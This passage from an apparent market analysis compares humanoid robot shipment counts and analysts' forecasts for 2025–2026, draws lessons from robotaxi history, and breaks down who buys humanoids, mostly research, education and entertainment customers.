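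| Counted by | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | n/a |
| Smart Analytics Global | n/a | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Industry alliance, Chinese makers only | n/a | Over 30,000 |

Most of the gap between Counterpoint's total and Smart Analytics Global's comes from the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, which Counterpoint credits with about 2,400 more robots. Counts also depend on the definition of a shipment. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025. According to 陈 (2026), in *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事*, Unitree's prospectus gives 5,511 shipped and 5,215 sold, because customers had not yet accepted the rest. Counterpoint also credits Tesla with up to 800 robots, nearly 5% of the 2025 total, although Tesla has not sold any to outsiders.

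The most recent figures, from Counterpoint, appear in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), published on 4 December. Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000. To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. That forecast was ambitious from the start, since makers' announced production targets add up to only about 112,000 a year by 2027, according to Live in the Future's *The World Built 16,000 Humanoid Robots Last Year*.

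Morgan Stanley's full-year forecast of 14,000 for China, by contrast, was too low. Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese customers made up more than 85% of world demand and Chinese makers more than 97% of supply. By either measure, China passed 14,000 in the first six months. Applying the same shares to Counterpoint's count gives 32,000 to 37,000 by September, and 46,000 to 52,000 for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third. The bank's June forecast of 50,000 therefore looks about right, but it was made when almost half the year was over. The bank also counts only sales to outside customers, so its own tally may be lower.

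Goldman Sachs's forecasts are for 2032 and 2035, so they can't be checked yet. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue at about $440 million in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and Smart Analytics Global expects about $1.6 billion in 2026. After 2026, sales would have to grow 25% a year to reach $6 billion by 2032, 42% a year to reach $38 billion by 2035, or 66% a year to reach $154 billion by 2035. All three are still possible, since sales would more than triple this year if the 2026 estimate is right, but one year of such growth is weak evidence of which is most likely.

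Robot shipments are ahead of Goldman's forecast. Goldman forecast more than 250,000 shipments in 2030, which would now require growth of about 47% a year. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone that year, and IDC raised its worldwide forecast from 510,000 in April to more than 750,000 in September. Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Goldman's forecast of $38 billion for 1.4 million robots implies an average price of about $27,000, which is already about the average price of a humanoid in 2026. But 卜 reports in *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测* that Morgan Stanley estimates half-size models make up about 70% of this year's shipments, mainly for entertainment, data collection, government projects and interactive services.

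Goldman also expected nearly all the humanoids shipped in 2030 to do industrial work. So far, growth has come mostly from other buyers.

### Why driverless cars took longer than companies promised

Companies that promised driverless fleets by about 2020 had seen impressive demonstrations. In October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, sent Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It reached 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, almost nine years after Mahan's ride.

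A demonstration can succeed long before a service can, because rare problems seldom show up in a short test. Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 1,000 miles. A ten-mile demonstration would go well 99 times out of 100. A fleet giving 400,000 five-mile rides a week would meet such situations 2,000 times a week. The company would need remote staff to deal with them, and some of these situations would end in a crash.

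Crashes also set companies back years. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked the person into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis 14 months later.

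Waymo's paid rides rose from about 10,000 a week in mid-2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Several factors probably helped Waymo. In August 2023 California's regulators let it charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Its software then needed less work for each new city, and the company could show officials there its safety record from earlier cities. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber supplies the passengers and manages the cars. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could also pay for years of losses. Alphabet committed another $5 billion in July 2024, and in February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from Alphabet and other investors.

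In 2018, Waymo planned to have 20,000 cars giving a million rides a day, which implied 50 rides per car. In late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars, each giving roughly 23 rides a day, for about 6% of the planned total. Growth has also slowed. Rides doubled about every four months between mid-2023 and August 2024, but took ten months to grow 1.6-fold after April 2025.

The market forecasts of that period were larger still. In 2017 the chip maker Intel forecast that driverless vehicles would generate $800 billion a year by 2035. Assuming $20 a ride, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides bring in about $416 million a year, or about 1/1,900 of Intel's forecast for 2035.

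Investors have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about driverless cars. Morgan Stanley valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018 and at $105 billion a year later, citing delays. Press reports put its value at about $30 billion when it first took outside money in 2020. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026. Ford's chief executive said in October 2022 that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Waymo reached 100,000 rides a week less than two years later, though he may still be right about profitability.

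Humanoid robots are now at the demonstration stage for most paid jobs. A robot that succeeds at 96% of picks, like the ones at Mercedes-Benz, makes ten picks in a row without a mistake about two times in three, so its maker can usually film a perfect run in one or two takes. The step from there to regular work need not take nine years, because a robot that drops a bracket inside a fenced area hurts nobody. Its owner can put it to work while it still makes mistakes, which a robotaxi company cannot do. But a humanoid needs new data and testing for many jobs, while a robotaxi company needed only driving and could sell the same ride in every city.

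### Who buys humanoids

Unitree's listing documents give the clearest picture of who buys humanoids, because Chinese regulators require the company to break down its revenue. Research and education made up 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays made up 17.4%, as Hernández Dalas (2026) reports in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*. Industry made up the remaining 9%.

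Even that 9% includes little physical labour. Live in the Future quotes the prospectus as saying that 50–70% of the industry revenue came from robots that receive visitors and guide them around company buildings. Only 15.7 million yuan (about $2.3 million) clearly came from industrial settings, according to 新浪's *人形机器人第一股宇树科技上市后的三道必答题* (2026). That would buy about 94 robots at Unitree's average price. Unitree says that most humanoids on the market are still being tested for possible uses.

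The evidence of paid work is stronger for Unitree's four-legged robots than for humanoids. The company sold 23,037 of them in 2025, more than four times its humanoid sales. Many went to schools, researchers and hobbyists, but power and oil companies use them to inspect substations, chemical parks and underground coal mines, which keeps people out of danger, according to Gasgoo.

For the industry as a whole, IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours took more than 85% of humanoids in 2025. Counterpoint's shares for the first half of 2026 show a modest shift:

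- more than 60% for entertainment, data production and research
- 19% for service and guidance, such as staffing shops
- 13% for manufacturing
- 5% for warehouses and logistics

Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of humanoid shipments in the same six months, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechNode. The difference from Counterpoint's data is probably because "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events, which Counterpoint counts as entertainment. An investor who saw only the 70% figure could easily conclude that most of the humanoids were doing work other than entertainment.

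Factory demand is nonetheless growing from a small base. Counterpoint's 18% share for manufacturing and logistics comes to about 4,000 robots in six months, compared with about 5,100 humanoids shipped for all purposes in the first half of 2025. AgiBot has placed groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers, raised its 2026 target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. In the United States, Agility Robotics has multi-year orders worth over $300 million for about 1,000 robots, or roughly $300,000 each, which presumably includes software and support. It shipped only about 150 robots in 2025.

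Industrial buyers also choose robots that aren't humanoid. State Grid, China's largest power company, ordered 5,000 four-legged robots, 3,000 two-armed robots and 500 humanoids for 6.8 billion yuan (almost $1 billion), so humanoids make up about 6% of the machines. 卜 lists the order among the signs of early commercial demand.

Some demand for humanoids comes from the industry itself. Developers and data centres buy robots to record demonstrations, often with money from investors or governments. Chinese companies working on robots and other physical AI raised 40.6 billion yuan (almost $6 billion) in 2025, according to 陈, about 13 times the world's humanoid revenue that year. Start-ups also get land and office space from local governments and loans on favourable terms from banks.

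In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, more than half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned against very similar products flooding the market and squeezing out research. According to a national report in June 2026, over 140 makers launched more than 330 humanoid models in 2025. Even on Counterpoint's worldwide count, that is an average of fewer than 50 robots per model.

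### What sales to laboratories show

A university buys a humanoid to study it, so the purchase does not show that the robot can do a worker's job, let alone more cheaply. Each laboratory also needs only a few. If 5,000 research groups each kept four humanoids and replaced them every three years, they would buy about 6,700 a year after their initial purchases, fewer than Unitree shipped to all its customers in the first half of 2026. Warehouses could buy far more, because their demand depends on how many people work in them, but only once the robots save money.

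Robot sales to researchers can grow several-fold in a year and then stop growing, so an analyst who assumes that growth will continue will overestimate the market. Entertainment sales may follow a similar path, since dancing robots draw fewer people once they are common in shopping centres. Rental companies could make sales fall faster, because if bookings drop, they can move the robots they already own between customers and stop buying new ones.

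Early sales still help makers by paying for factories, lowering the price of parts and getting robots to people who write software for them. Unitree, which earned a profit in 2025, has used sales of robot dogs and research humanoids to pay for better machines, much as Waymo used Alphabet's money to keep going while it had few passengers. These sales could help makers reach the industrial market sooner, but makers can't tell from them how large that market will be.

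Repeat orders from factories after a year's use, the hours the robots work and the share of rental customers who renew are better evidence of demand for robot labour than shipment counts, which include none of these. The size of the robots shipped is a rougher sign, because a small humanoid can carry very little. Morgan Stanley expects full-size models to rise from about 30% of shipments in 2026 to about 50% in 2027 and 70% in 2028. Counterpoint forecast that 72% of new humanoids would go to logistics, manufacturing and car plants in 2027, which would require that share to quadruple from the first half of 2026. Counterpoint has since become more cautious. In August it said that service and industrial uses together would overtake entertainment, data production and research over the next five years.
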